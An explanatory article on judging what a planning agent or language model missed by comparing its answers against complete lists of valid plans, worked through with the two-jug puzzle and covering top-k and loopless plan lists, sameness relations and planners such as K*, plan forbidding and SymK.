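# Judging what an agent missed against a complete list of valid plans

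## Planning tasks, plans and complete lists

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Most such problems have more than one solution. For example, a van can visit the same addresses in several orders. When an agent (a person, a program or a language model) gives one solution, or none, an evaluator may want to know what it overlooked. The evaluator can't tell from the agent's answer alone, because an agent can only overlook solutions that exist. For some tasks, a program can list every valid solution, and the evaluator can compare the agent's answers with that list.

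A 2025 dispute shows what goes wrong without that knowledge. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on puzzles of increasing size, including a river crossing in which N actors and their N agents cross in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models rarely got past five valid moves, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was limited. But the boat still held only three people when N grew past five. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, which for a boat of three means at most five pairs. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same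 limit from its own analysis.

The larger instances have no valid plans, so a model that fails on them hasn't missed one. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept to solvable instances, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. *The Illusion of Thinking* has since confined its analysis to fewer than six pairs, and replies that most models already collapse at three pairs, where a solution of 11 moves exists. This is the right sort of reply, because a model that fails at three pairs has missed a valid plan. Both sides argue from facts about the puzzle that don't appear in any transcript of a model's attempt.

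### States, actions and plans

*Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) defines a planning task as a finite set of variables, a finite set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a cost for each action. A *state* gives every variable one value. Each *action* has a *precondition* and an *effect*. The precondition is the values that certain variables must have before the agent can take the action, and the effect is the values that certain variables have afterwards. Variables outside the effect keep their values. The goal specifies values for some of the variables, so several states may satisfy it.

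A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Each action's precondition must hold when its turn comes. The *cost* of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is *optimal* if no other plan has a lower cost. A *planner* is a program that takes a planning task as input and searches for plans. A plan need not be sensible, so a sequence that undoes its own work three times and then reaches the goal is still a plan.

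### The two jugs

A small task that appears in the film *Die Hard with a Vengeance* illustrates the definitions. The agent has a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, both unmarked and initially empty, and a tap with unlimited water. The goal is to have 4 litres in the larger jug. Two variables describe a state, the litres in the large jug and the litres in the small one, so (5, 0) means that the large jug is full and the small one is empty.

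FizzBee's *Die Hard*, a tutorial for a model checker (a program that explores the states a formal system can reach), gives the task six actions:

- fill large, fill small
- empty large, empty small
- pour large into small, pour small into large

A pour stops when the source jug is empty or the receiving jug is full. If the large jug holds L litres and the small one holds S, pouring large into small therefore moves min(L, 3 − S) litres, and pouring small into large moves min(S, 5 − L). Every action costs 1, so a plan's cost is its number of steps.

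The FizzBee tutorial's basic model lets the agent fill a jug that is already full. Without guard conditions against such moves, every plan also appears in versions padded with idle steps. The tutorial suggests adding guards as an exercise and says they make no difference to this problem, which is true for finding the shortest plan but not for listing all plans. The task therefore forbids any action that changes nothing. The agent can fill only a jug that is not full, empty only a jug that is not empty, and pour only from a jug with water into a jug with room.

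The action names include the jug and the direction but not the amount. Under the strict definition of Katz and colleagues, where an effect sets a variable to a fixed value, the pour that turns (5, 0) into (2, 3) and the pour that turns (2, 0) into (0, 2) would be two separate actions. Under the shorter names, both are "pour large into small". The choice between these naming schemes determines whether two plans consist of the same actions.

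There are 6 × 4 = 24 conceivable states if each jug holds a whole number of litres. Every action leaves at least one jug full or empty, which rules out the eight states where both are partly full. The agent can reach the other 16. Two of them, (4, 0) and (4, 3), satisfy the goal.

An agent can start by filling either jug, and each start leads to a plan that never returns to an earlier state:

| Step | Large-first plan | State (large, small) | Small-first plan | State (large, small) |
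|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0) | start | (0, 0) |
| 1 | fill large | (5, 0) | fill small | (0, 3) |
| 2 | pour large into small | (2, 3) | pour small into large | (3, 0) |
| 3 | empty small | (2, 0) | fill small | (3, 3) |
| 4 | pour large into small | (0, 2) | pour small into large | (5, 1) |
| 5 | fill large | (5, 2) | empty large | (0, 1) |
| 6 | pour large into small | (4, 3) | pour small into large | (1, 0) |
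| 7 | | | fill small | (1, 3) |
| 8 | | | pour small into large | (4, 0) |

The large-first plan is optimal. A solver published on Hackage, the archive of Haskell software, searches the task to increasing depths and first finds a state with 4 litres in the large jug at 6 steps. FizzBee mistakenly adds that the six steps use each of the six actions once. The plan actually fills the large jug twice, pours large into small three times and empties the small jug once. The small-first plan uses only the other three actions, so the two plans share none. Together they pass through 15 of the 16 reachable states, all except the one with both jugs full.

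Other plans also take eight steps or fewer. For instance, an agent could fill the small jug, empty it and then follow the large-first plan.

### What makes a list complete

A list of plans is *sound* if everything on it is a plan, and *complete* if every plan is on it. An evaluator using an unsound list may blame an agent for missing something that would not have worked, while one using an incomplete list may not notice a real oversight. Soundness is easy to check by carrying out each entry and seeing whether it reaches the goal. Completeness can't be established by examining the entries, because they don't show whether any plans are missing.

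No finite list of jug plans is complete, because the agent can fill and empty the small jug any number of times before solving the task. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) describes the set of all plans for a task as possibly infinite. A list therefore needs a limit. One option is a *cost bound*, the largest plan cost that the list covers. Planning researchers call the set of all plans at or below this bound the *top-quality set*. Another option is to choose a number k and ask for the k lowest-cost plans, the *top-k set*. Katz and colleagues define this set by two conditions. If a plan is in the set, every lower-cost plan must be there too, and the set may hold fewer than k plans only if the task has no others. For k = 1, this is the ordinary search for an optimal plan.

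Which plans an agent has missed depends on the cost bound. Suppose an agent produces only the large-first plan. At a cost bound of 6, that is the only plan on the list, so the agent has missed nothing. Raising the bound to 8 adds the small-first plan, which the agent did not produce.

Neither finding a plan nor visiting every state produces a list of every plan. Hypothesis' *Solving the Water Jug Problem from Die Hard 3* applies Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, to the puzzle. The tool generates sequences of actions and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, here that the large jug never holds 4 litres. The sequence that breaks it is the large-first plan. That plan is valid, but the code includes a warning that the default number of attempts is not always enough to find one, so an empty result would not have proved that no plan exists. TLA+ By Example, an online course in a specification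 language, takes the same approach with a checker that works through the reachable states systematically and stops at a shortest solution. If no solution existed, this checker would prove it. It still does not list every plan because, as the course explains, a graph with cycles can represent infinitely many paths, and the checker does not go through them one by one. Planners that list every plan within a bound need additional techniques.

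All of this holds inside the model. Classical planning, as Speck describes it, assumes a single agent in a world that it can observe fully, that does not change by itself, and where each action has one certain outcome. It also assumes that the environment is fully known. This is the demanding assumption for a complete list, because the model has to contain everything that can happen. A person with a real cylindrical 5-litre jug can fill it and tilt it until the water line runs from the rim to the opposite edge of the base, which leaves exactly half. None of the six actions does that. A plan that relies on tilting will therefore be missing from even a complete list drawn from the model, and its absence shows only that tilting is not in the model.

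### Three kinds of reference

The simplest reference is a single correct answer. *Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?* (2024) includes a water-jug item that asks for the minimum number of pours needed to reach a goal. One stored number is enough to mark the answer, but the answer doesn't show which routes the solver saw. When several answers are right, a key that lists only one can mark correct answers wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles in which the answer has to fit several clues at once. In a review of answers first marked wrong, the paper found that GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol had each given three correct alternatives, and the best human annotator had given one.

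A *validator* is a program that checks whether a given answer is correct without needing a list of the other correct answers. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) uses validators for nine kinds of puzzle, including the water jugs. They apply the definition of a plan to a sequence of moves, so every action must be legal in the state where it occurs, and the last state must be a goal state. A validator accepts both jug plans, while an answer key with only one of them would reject the other. But when an agent submits the large-first plan, the validator does not show that a small-first plan also exists, and when an agent fails, it does not show whether any valid plan exists.

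With a complete list, one can answer both questions. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, build puzzles with exactly two, four or six valid solutions, so every valid output matches one known solution and they can ask about each solution a model did not give. They chose puzzles because the set of correct answers in open-ended generation is unknown. Some references provide more than a validator but less than a complete list. ModeBench, the benchmark in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), has a verifier that reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. For some domains it also has a catalogue of known solutions, but the catalogue may not contain everything the verifier would accept. An answer outside the catalogue may therefore be correct, and counting only the catalogued solutions a model missed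 can understate how many it missed in total.

### Plans and finished assignments

In some of the puzzles in these studies, the answer is a route, and in others it is an end state. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) uses 270 puzzles, each with between three and eight correct answers. In the maze puzzles an answer is a shortest path, and in the arithmetic puzzles it is a way of combining four numbers to make 24. All the paths through a maze end on the same square, so a list of end states would not distinguish them. In the rook puzzles an answer is a placement of pieces on a board, and in the Sudoku puzzles it is a legal entry, regardless of how the solver arrived at it. ModeBench includes both kinds of puzzle. Its Countdown problems also involve combining given numbers to make a target, and d'Aliberti and colleagues count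 different routes to the same result as different solutions. In its graph colouring problems, the solutions are different finished colourings.

Only puzzles that require a sequence of actions are planning tasks. A logic grid or a Sudoku requires a finished assignment of values, and has no initial state or order of events. Each entry could be treated as an action, but this would add plans to the list without adding new answers. For example, the symbolic problems of Hou and Tang assign five entities to five different values. Each solution could be entered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so the list would contain 120 plans for the same answer.

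Assignments are also easier to list. That same problem has only 120 ways to match the entities to the values, and a program can test each one against the clues and keep those that pass. The jug problem has no finite set of candidates until someone sets a cost bound. Once a complete list exists, an evaluator can use it the same way in both cases, by looking for each valid solution among the agent's answers and naming any that are missing.

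## When two plans count as the same strategy

A list of every plan within a cost bound is often far longer than anyone needs. *Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2020) describes a delivery task with two cities, three trucks, an aeroplane and four packages. The task has 6,602,112 optimal plans, each with 20 actions. Half are reorderings of one plan, and the rest are reorderings of a second plan that differs only in using another truck in the same city. An evaluator who counted every plan separately would conclude that an agent that found one plan had missed 6,602,111 others, even though about half of those consist of exactly the same actions.

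Loops also lengthen the list. *Loopless Top-K Planning* (von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck, 2022) gives an airport task in which some of the best plans move an aeroplane to a free runway, back to its starting position and then to the same runway again. It also describes a lift task in which only moving the lift has a cost. A passenger can board and leave any number of times at no cost, so the task has infinitely many optimal plans, and no cost bound removes them. Other plans contain steps that reach a new state but don't help reach the goal, such as emptying the small jug once the large one holds 4 litres.

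To get a usable list, the evaluator needs a stated rule for when one plan makes another redundant, called a *sameness relation*. A *strategy* is a class of plans that this rule treats as one way of solving the task.

### Four kinds of list

Planning researchers use four main kinds of list, each with a cost bound q. Two of the definitions refer to the *multiset* of a plan π's actions, written MS(π), which records how often each action occurs but not in what order.

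- The *top-quality* list, as before, contains every plan within the bound.
- The *unordered* list needs only one plan from each group of plans with the same multiset of actions.
- The *loopless* list contains every plan that costs at most q and visits no state twice.
- The *subset* list leaves out any plan whose actions include all those of another plan and at least one more.

Reordering a plan's actions can make it invalid. For instance, no plan for the jug task can begin by pouring, because both jugs start empty. The unordered list groups only valid sequences.

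Katz and Sohrabi (2022), in *Who Needs These Operators Anyway*, introduced the subset list and also tried a stricter version that ignores how often an action occurs. Given the plans *aba* and *abc*, where each letter is an action, the stricter version drops *abc* because it uses every kind of action in *aba*. If repeats count, *abc* stays because it contains only one *a*. In their experiments, the stricter version gave a shorter list on only 5 of 327 tasks. The definition requires a dropped plan to have at least one extra action, so two reorderings of the same minimal plan both belong on the subset list, but their planner drops one of them.

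### One definition for all four

In *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*, Katz and colleagues replaced these separate definitions with a single one. Let R be any relation between plans, and read (π, π′) ∈ R as "π dominates π′", meaning that a list with π on it can do without π′. A set of plans P solves the task for the bound q if it meets three conditions:

1. Every plan on the list is within the bound: cost(π) ≤ q for every π ∈ P.
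2. A plan on the list dominates each plan within the bound that is not on it: for every π′ ∉ P with cost(π′) ≤ q, there is a π ∈ P such that (π, π′) ∈ R.
3. The list has no spare entries: no smaller set contained in P meets the first two conditions.

The second condition makes the list complete by allowing a plan to be left out only if a plan on the list accounts for it. Each kind of list comes from a different choice of R.

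| List | π dominates π′ when | Always finite? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quality | never | no |
| Unordered | MS(π) = MS(π′) | no |
| Loopless | π visits no state twice, and π′ visits some state of π more than once | yes |
| Subset | MS(π) ⊂ MS(π′) | yes |

If every action has a positive cost, only finitely many plans fit within a cost bound, so all four lists are finite. If boarding and leaving the lift are free, a passenger can repeat them any number of times within the bound. Each repetition adds actions to the multiset, so the resulting plans are not reorderings of one another, and the unordered list is infinite too. The loopless list is finite even without a cost bound, because a task has finitely many states and a loopless plan visits each at most once. Katz and Sohrabi prove that the same is true of the subset list. Cutting the loops out of a plan leaves a plan with fewer actions, which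 dominates the original, so the subset list contains only loopless plans.

R does not have to be an *equivalence relation*, which would put every plan in exactly one class. Under the loopless relation, for example, the small-first jug plan dominates the plan "fill the small jug, empty it, then follow the large-first plan" only because the longer plan returns to (0, 0), where every plan starts. The loopless list is correct, but the relation doesn't show which strategy a looping answer belongs to. To find out, an evaluator can cut out the loops and look at the plan that remains.

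A looser relation can leave the length of the list undecided. Suppose two plans count as the same if they differ in at most one step. Plan *x* may then count as the same as both *b* and *c*, although *b* and *c* differ in two steps. If these are the only plans, the lists {*x*} and {*b*, *c*} both meet all three conditions. An agent that produces *x* covers all of the first list but, if plans must match exactly, none of the second. The four relations in the table don't have this problem, because each gives a list of fixed length for a given task and bound.

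### Fourteen jug plans

With a cost bound of 8, the jug task has few enough plans to count by hand. There is one plan of six steps, one of seven and twelve of eight. The count includes plans that reach 4 litres and then continue, as long as they also end with 4 litres in the large jug.

The six-step plan is the large-first plan. The seven-step plan adds one more "empty small" at the end. One of the eight-step plans is the small-first plan. The other eleven are versions of the large-first plan with two extra steps:

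- Six take three steps instead of one to reach (5, 0). They begin with fill large, fill small, empty small; fill small, fill large, empty small; fill large, empty large, fill large; fill small, empty small, fill large; fill large, pour into small, pour back; or fill small, pour into large, fill large.
- Three make a detour in the middle. At (2, 0) the agent fills and empties the small jug, at (0, 2) it pours the water into the large jug and back, and at (5, 2) it empties and refills the large jug.
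- Two continue after reaching (4, 3). The agent either pours from small to large and back, or empties the small jug and refills it.

One can check that no plan is missing by starting from (0, 0) and counting the action sequences that lead to each state after one step, two steps and so on. No sequence of five or fewer steps ends with 4 litres in the large jug. One sequence of six steps does, as do one of seven steps and 12 of eight steps.

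The next table groups the plans by their multisets, so each row is one class of the unordered relation.

| Actions in the plan | Top-quality | Loopless | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-first plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-first, plus one empty small | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-first, plus one fill small and one empty small | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-first, plus one fill large and one empty large | 2 | 0 | 0 |
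| Large-first, plus one pour in each direction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-first, plus one fill small and one pour small into large | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small-first plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **5** | **2** |

An agent that always gives the six-step plan covers one entry on every list. Its *coverage*, the share of the reference strategies that it produces at least once, is therefore 1/14 (7%) on the top-quality list, 1/7 (14%) on the unordered list, 1/5 (20%) on the loopless list, and 1/2 (50%) on the subset list, even though it behaves identically in all four cases. Coverage also depends, to a lesser extent, on whether plans must stop when they first reach the goal. If they must, the top-quality list shrinks from fourteen plans to eleven and the loopless list from five to four, so the same agent covers 9% of the top-quality list and 25% of the loopless one.

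Thirteen of the fourteen plans are the large-first plan with or without detours. This imbalance comes from the eight-step bound. The large-first plan needs only six steps, so an agent can waste the other two in many ways, while the small-first plan needs all eight. An agent that picked uniformly at random from the fourteen plans would have a (13/14)¹⁰ chance, about 48%, of never choosing the small-first plan in ten attempts. For an agent that chose evenly between the two strategies, that chance would be 1 in 1,024. A model that rarely gives the small-first plan may therefore just be sampling evenly from the full list of plans. Before calling an agent biased towards one strategy, the evaluator has to say whether an unbiased agent would choose evenly between plans or between strategies.

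### Cases where the relations disagree

Two plans with the same actions in different orders may not be equally good for the user. Suppose the user suspects that the small jug leaks and wants it filled from the tap before relying on it to measure. Five jug plans consist of the large-first actions plus one "fill small" and one "empty small". In three of them, the agent fills the small jug from the tap before pouring anything into it, and in the other two it does so only afterwards. The unordered relation puts all five in one class, and the plan chosen to represent the class may be one of those two.

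*Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for keeping some orders and ignoring others. First, the model may lack a precondition or an effect, so a plan that is valid in the model can fail in practice while a reordering of it works. Second, the user may have preferences that the model leaves out, such as whether a rover samples soil or takes a picture first. Third, some orders are known to be irrelevant, such as the order of separate drives in a transport task. The paper's relation uses a set X of actions whose order matters. Two plans count as the same if they contain the same actions, each the same number of times, and the actions in X appear in the same order. If X is empty, this is the unordered relation. If X contains every action, no two different plans count as the same. If X contains "fill small" and "empty small", the five jug plans fall into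 three classes, and the unordered list grows from seven entries to nine.

In their experiments, they specified X by hand for 52 planning domains. On 216 of the 325 tasks where they could compare the sizes of all the lists, preserving the chosen orders gave a longer list than ignoring order. That list could still be far shorter than the list of all plans. In one task, preserving the chosen orders reduced about 4 million plans to 8.

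Whether a safer detour stays on the list depends on how it differs from the direct plan. If a van takes a safer road through a village, its drives replace the direct drive. Neither plan contains the other, so both stay on the subset list. But if the van drives to a petrol station and back before taking the direct road, it adds actions to the direct plan. In a model that doesn't track fuel, the van returns to the state it left, so the detour is a loop and both the loopless and subset lists exclude it. If the model tracks fuel, the van returns in a different state, so the plan is loopless. The subset list still excludes it because it contains all the actions of the direct plan. If the goal also requires a full tank at the end, the direct plan is no longer valid, and the detour stays on every list.

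von Tschammer and colleagues accept that plans with loops sometimes matter. Their examples include users whose preferences are not fully known, and searches in a simplified model for a plan that has to work in the real problem. In the second case, two states that look identical in the simplified model may differ in reality, and what looks like a loop may be a necessary step.

A superfluous action can be useful even when the model includes its effect. The seven-step jug plan ends by emptying the small jug. This step is superfluous under the subset relation because the goal is only to have 4 litres in the large jug, but it would be useful to someone who needs the small jug for something else. The loopless list keeps the plan because (4, 3) and (4, 0) are different states.

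The relations that compare actions also depend on the naming scheme. If each action's name includes the amount of water it moves, there are still fourteen plans, five of them loopless. But the unordered list grows from seven entries to nine, because the three plans that pour back and forth now move different amounts. The subset list grows from two to three. The new entry begins by filling the small jug and pouring its 3 litres into the large one, so filling the large jug then takes only 2 litres. The large-first plan no longer dominates this entry, because it fills the large jug with 5 litres twice and the new entry does so only once. As a result, the agent that always gives six steps drops from 50% to 33%.

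Coarser names have the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator records only "fill", "empty" and "pour", without saying which jug. The large-first plan then has two fills, three pours and one emptying, and the small-first plan has three fills, four pours and one emptying. Because the small-first plan now contains all the actions of the large-first plan, the subset list has one entry and the agent covers 100% of it.

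### A fact about the task or a choice of the evaluator

These cases make the relation look like a choice, and some planners treat it openly as one. In behaviour planning, which *Behaviour Planning* (2024) introduced, the person modelling the task picks the features that matter, and two plans are the same if they agree on all of them. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, applied this to three tasks. In a version of the Aladdin story, two plots count as the same if the same characters end up married, however they got there. For a redesign of the town of St Andrews, the features are scores for sustainability and diversity of land use. In a level of Super Mario Land, they separate plans in which Mario kills an enemy from plans in which he avoids it. (Other planners don't form classes at all, and measure how far apart two plans are.)

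The same method can divide the fourteen jug plans in several ways, depending on which feature is used to group them. Ten plans begin by filling the large jug and four by filling the small one. Twelve end with the small jug full and two with it empty. Without superfluous actions, thirteen are versions of the large-first plan and one is a small-first plan. Each division gives two strategies, but the groups differ, so a reader cannot tell from the number of strategies alone what an evaluator counted.

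Computer scientists have had a similar argument about algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation between programs captures the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". For example, a programmer can write Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers with either division or repeated subtraction, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Removing the names of the jugs erased the difference between the jug plans in much the same way. The paper also argues that the intended use affects the answer, and that a series of tiny changes can turn one algorithm into a very different one with no clear point where the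 first becomes the second.

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls whether two programs are essentially the same "a subjective decision", but places the possible answers between two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm. For plans, the first extreme counts each plan in the top-quality list as its own strategy. The second counts all plans that reach the goal as the same strategy, so any correct answer covers them all.

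There is also a case for treating sameness as a fact about the task. A person may choose the relation, but once the model, the bound and the relation are fixed, a program can work out which plans belong together, whatever the evaluator thinks of an agent. Some relations also follow from the structure of the task. Cutting a loop out of a plan always leaves a plan, whatever the user wants. The two trucks in the delivery task are interchangeable because swapping them leaves the model unchanged, and Katz and colleagues use a program that detects such symmetries. *Unordered* lists still separate plans that use different trucks, because their actions differ. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) gives a precise definition of sameness for a simple kind of program, although it presents the resulting concept of an algorithm only as "a reasonable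 approximation" of the intuitive one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. The structure of the task determines what each relation implies, but the purpose of the evaluation has to determine which relation to use. Even plans that differ only in which of two interchangeable trucks they use are separate answers for someone who has to tell a particular driver to come to work. The evaluator should choose the relation before seeing the agent's answers, since otherwise anyone could choose one to produce a coverage of 7% or 50%.

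Some findings depend less on the choice. The small-first plan is on all four lists, and it stays there when the action names include amounts of water. It disappears only when the names leave out which jug the agent is using, and nobody could carry out a plan written that way. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in reporting that an agent never found the small-first plan than in reporting any single coverage figure.

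## How planners list every plan

An *optimal planner* returns one plan and guarantees that no other plan has a lower cost. For the jug task, it returns the large-first plan. An evaluator learns that the lowest possible cost is 6, but not whether another six-step plan exists or what the seven- and eight-step plans are.

*Top-k planning* extends the guarantee from one plan to the k lowest-cost plans, called a top-k set. Riabov, Sohrabi and Udrea (2014) introduced the problem in *New Algorithms for the Top-K Planning Problem*. A task can have more than one top-k set because plans can tie on cost. For the jug task, the top-2 set is the six-step and seven-step plans. The third plan can be any of the twelve eight-step plans, so there are twelve correct top-3 sets. Even a top-13 set may lack the small-first plan. An evaluator who needs every plan should therefore fix a cost bound and run the planner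 until it returns a plan above that bound. With a bound of 8, this happens at the fifteenth plan, which has nine steps, so the first fourteen are all the plans within the bound.

### K* search

A plan corresponds to a path through a graph in which the nodes are states and the edges are actions. Finding the k cheapest plans is therefore the same as finding the k shortest paths from the initial state to a goal state. Eppstein's algorithm, published in 1998, does this in three steps:

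1. It works backwards from the goal and computes d(s), the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each state s. It also records one cheapest next action for each state.
2. For every other action a, leading from s to s′, it computes a *detour cost*, cost(a) + d(s′) − d(s). This is how much the agent loses by taking that action and then continuing as cheaply as possible.
3. It lists combinations of detours in order of their total cost. Each combination gives one path, because the agent follows the recorded actions between detours.

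In the jug task, the goal is 6 steps from (0, 0) and 7 steps from (0, 3). Filling the small jug first therefore adds 1 + 7 − 6 = 2 steps, and the shortest plans that begin this way, including the small-first plan, take 8 steps. The agent could stop at (4, 3). If it empties the small jug instead, it reaches another goal state with 1 more step, which gives the seven-step plan.

Eppstein's algorithm needs the whole graph in memory. K*, which Aljazzar and Leue published in 2011, builds only as much of the graph as it needs. It uses A*, a standard search method that always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. When A* reaches the goal, K* pauses it and looks for paths in the part of the graph built so far. K* then alternates between the two searches and compares their progress to decide whether it must extend the graph before it can safely return the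 next path.

Riabov and colleagues timed both algorithms on tasks in which each plan is a possible explanation for a series of observations of a computer system. On the largest tasks, Eppstein's algorithm took 295 seconds on average to find 50 plans, while K* took 5.35 seconds. Asking K* for 1,000 plans raised its average to only 9.13 seconds. Part of the gap comes from the implementation, because the K* program avoided a preparatory step that took about half of the Eppstein program's time.

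### Forbidding the plans already found

Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018) proposed *plan forbidding* in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*. The program finds an optimal plan with an ordinary optimal planner, rewrites the task to make only that plan invalid, and runs the planner again. The rewritten task must keep every other plan valid at the same cost.

The rewritten task has a flag that is on as long as the agent has followed the forbidden plan exactly. A set of markers records how far along that plan the agent is. The goal now also requires the flag to be off. To keep the flag and markers correct, the program replaces each action of the forbidden plan with several copies:

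- A *following* copy for each time the action occurs in the plan. The agent can use it only at that point in the plan, and it moves the marker forward.
- A *leaving* copy, which the agent can use only when the plan calls for a different action. It turns the flag off.
- A *free* copy, for use once the flag is off.

An action that doesn't occur in the forbidden plan has a single copy, which turns the flag off. No action turns it back on.

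In the first round on the jug task, the planner returns the large-first plan. The program then rewrites the task, which grows from 2 variables and 6 actions to 10 variables and 15 actions. An agent that repeats the large-first plan in the new task reaches (4, 3) with the flag still on, so it has not met the goal.

In the second round, the planner returns the seven-step plan. Its first six steps are the forbidden plan, and the seventh is "empty small". That action is also step 3 of the forbidden plan, but the marker is now past the last step, so the agent uses the leaving copy. This turns the flag off at (4, 0), and the agent has met the goal. The program then adds a second flag and a second set of markers for the seven-step plan, and the goal now requires both flags to be off.

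| Round | What the goal requires besides 4 litres | Plan returned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | large-first plan | 6 |
| 2 | a departure from the large-first plan | large-first plan, then "empty small" | 7 |
| 3 | departures from both earlier plans | any one of the twelve eight-step plans | 8 |

The small-first plan can appear in any round from the third to the fourteenth, depending on how the planner breaks ties.

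Some ways of rewriting the task cause the planner to miss valid plans. An earlier method that Riabov and colleagues tested creates a new task for each step of a plan it has found, and in that task the step's action cannot occur at the same position. As they note, this method never finds a plan that begins with a complete plan from its list. On the jug task, it would miss the seven-step plan and the two eight-step plans that continue after (4, 3). It would list eleven plans, all of them valid, and a reader could not tell from the list that any were missing.

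Forbidding one plan per round is slow when there are thousands of plans, and the task grows with each round. Katz and colleagues therefore derive further plans from each one they find, and forbid them together. They reorder actions that don't affect each other, which turns one plan into 16 in a task where a robot with two arms carries four balls to another room. They also swap interchangeable objects, such as the two arms. When two plans pass through the same state, they combine them by following one plan up to that state and the other from there on. A combined plan can be longer than either original. For example, filling and emptying the small jug before following the seven-step plan takes nine steps. The program holds such plans back until it has found all the shorter ones.

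For the unordered list, which needs only one plan from each group of reorderings, Katz and colleagues changed the rewriting in 2020 to count how often the agent uses each action. The flag for a forbidden plan turns off only when the agent uses some action more often than that plan does, so all reorderings of the plan are forbidden at once. With a bound of 8, listing the jug task's plans takes seven rounds, plus an eighth to confirm the list is finished, instead of fourteen plus a fifteenth. This rewriting also forbids any plan that uses only some of the forbidden plan's actions. To avoid losing such a plan, the optimal planner has to return the shortest plan first when several tie for optimal.

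### Searching whole sets of states

*Symbolic search* stores a set of states as a *decision diagram*, a compressed graph of yes-or-no questions that determines whether a given state belongs to the set. A small diagram can represent a very large set, and the planner can compute the successors of all its states at once instead of one by one. SymK, the planner Speck describes in his thesis, uses symbolic search for top-k planning.

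On the jug task, the search starts with the set {(0, 0)}. After one step the set is {(5, 0), (0, 3)}, and after two steps it is {(0, 0), (5, 3), (2, 3), (3, 0)}. An ordinary search for one optimal plan would drop (0, 0), because it has already reached that state in fewer steps. A search for all plans has to keep it, because some plans return to the start.

A state with 4 litres in the large jug, (4, 3), first appears after six steps. The planner then works backwards. It looks in the previous set for states from which one action leads to (4, 3), finds only (5, 2), and repeats this until it reaches the start. This gives the large-first plan. The planner then resumes the forward search. After eight steps the set contains both goal states. Working backwards from (4, 3) gives eleven plans, and from (4, 0) gives one, the small-first plan.

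### Programs for a single kind of puzzle

A benchmark that uses only one kind of puzzle doesn't need a general planner. In the n-queens puzzle, for instance, the goal is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two attack each other. A short program can place one queen per column and return to the previous column whenever the next one has no safe square. It abandons a partial placement only when no later queen could repair it, so it finds every solution. There are 92 for 8 queens and 365,596 for 14.

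For puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24, a program can try every expression. There are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations from the usual four, and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. Many of them are the same calculation written differently, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, so the evaluator needs a sameness relation here too.

Logic puzzles suit a general constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. Each time the solver finds a solution, a new condition rules that solution out and the solver runs again, as in plan forbidding. This repeats until the solver proves that no solution remains.

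Studies of language models tend to use problems with far fewer solutions than the 14-queens puzzle. For example, the puzzles in Hou and Tang and in Wang and colleagues each have at most eight.

### How the planners compare

In 2018, Katz and colleagues compared plan forbidding with K* on 1,667 tasks from the International Planning Competition, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task. They asked for up to 10,000 plans. In 2024, *Behaviour Planning* compared plan forbidding with SymK on 1,450 tasks, with 30 minutes and 16 GB, and accepted plans up to twice the optimal length. The table shows how many tasks each planner found k plans for. The 2018 results are for the best version of each planner, and the 2024 results for plan forbidding are for the version that solved the most tasks.

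| k | Forbidding, 2018 | K*, 2018 | Forbidding, 2024 | SymK, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 631 | 758 |
| 10 | 927 | about 452 | 583 | 727 |
| 100 | 841 | about 452 | 377 | 575 |
| 1,000 | 574 | about 452 | 102 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 423 | 452 | – | – |

K*'s performance hardly depends on k, because it either finds all the plans quickly or finds none. Plan forbidding solves more tasks when k is small, and K* overtakes it at about k = 4,320. The comparison also reflects the estimates that guide the two searches. K* needs *consistent* estimates, which never fall by more than an action's cost when the agent takes that action. K* therefore couldn't use one of the strongest estimates available, but the forbidding planner could.

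SymK solved more tasks than plan forbidding at every k in the 2024 comparison. The forbidding planner was designed for diverse planning and generates many more plans than the user requests, so the gap isn't due only to the difference between the two methods. Speck also reports that symbolic search did better than other methods for both small and large k.

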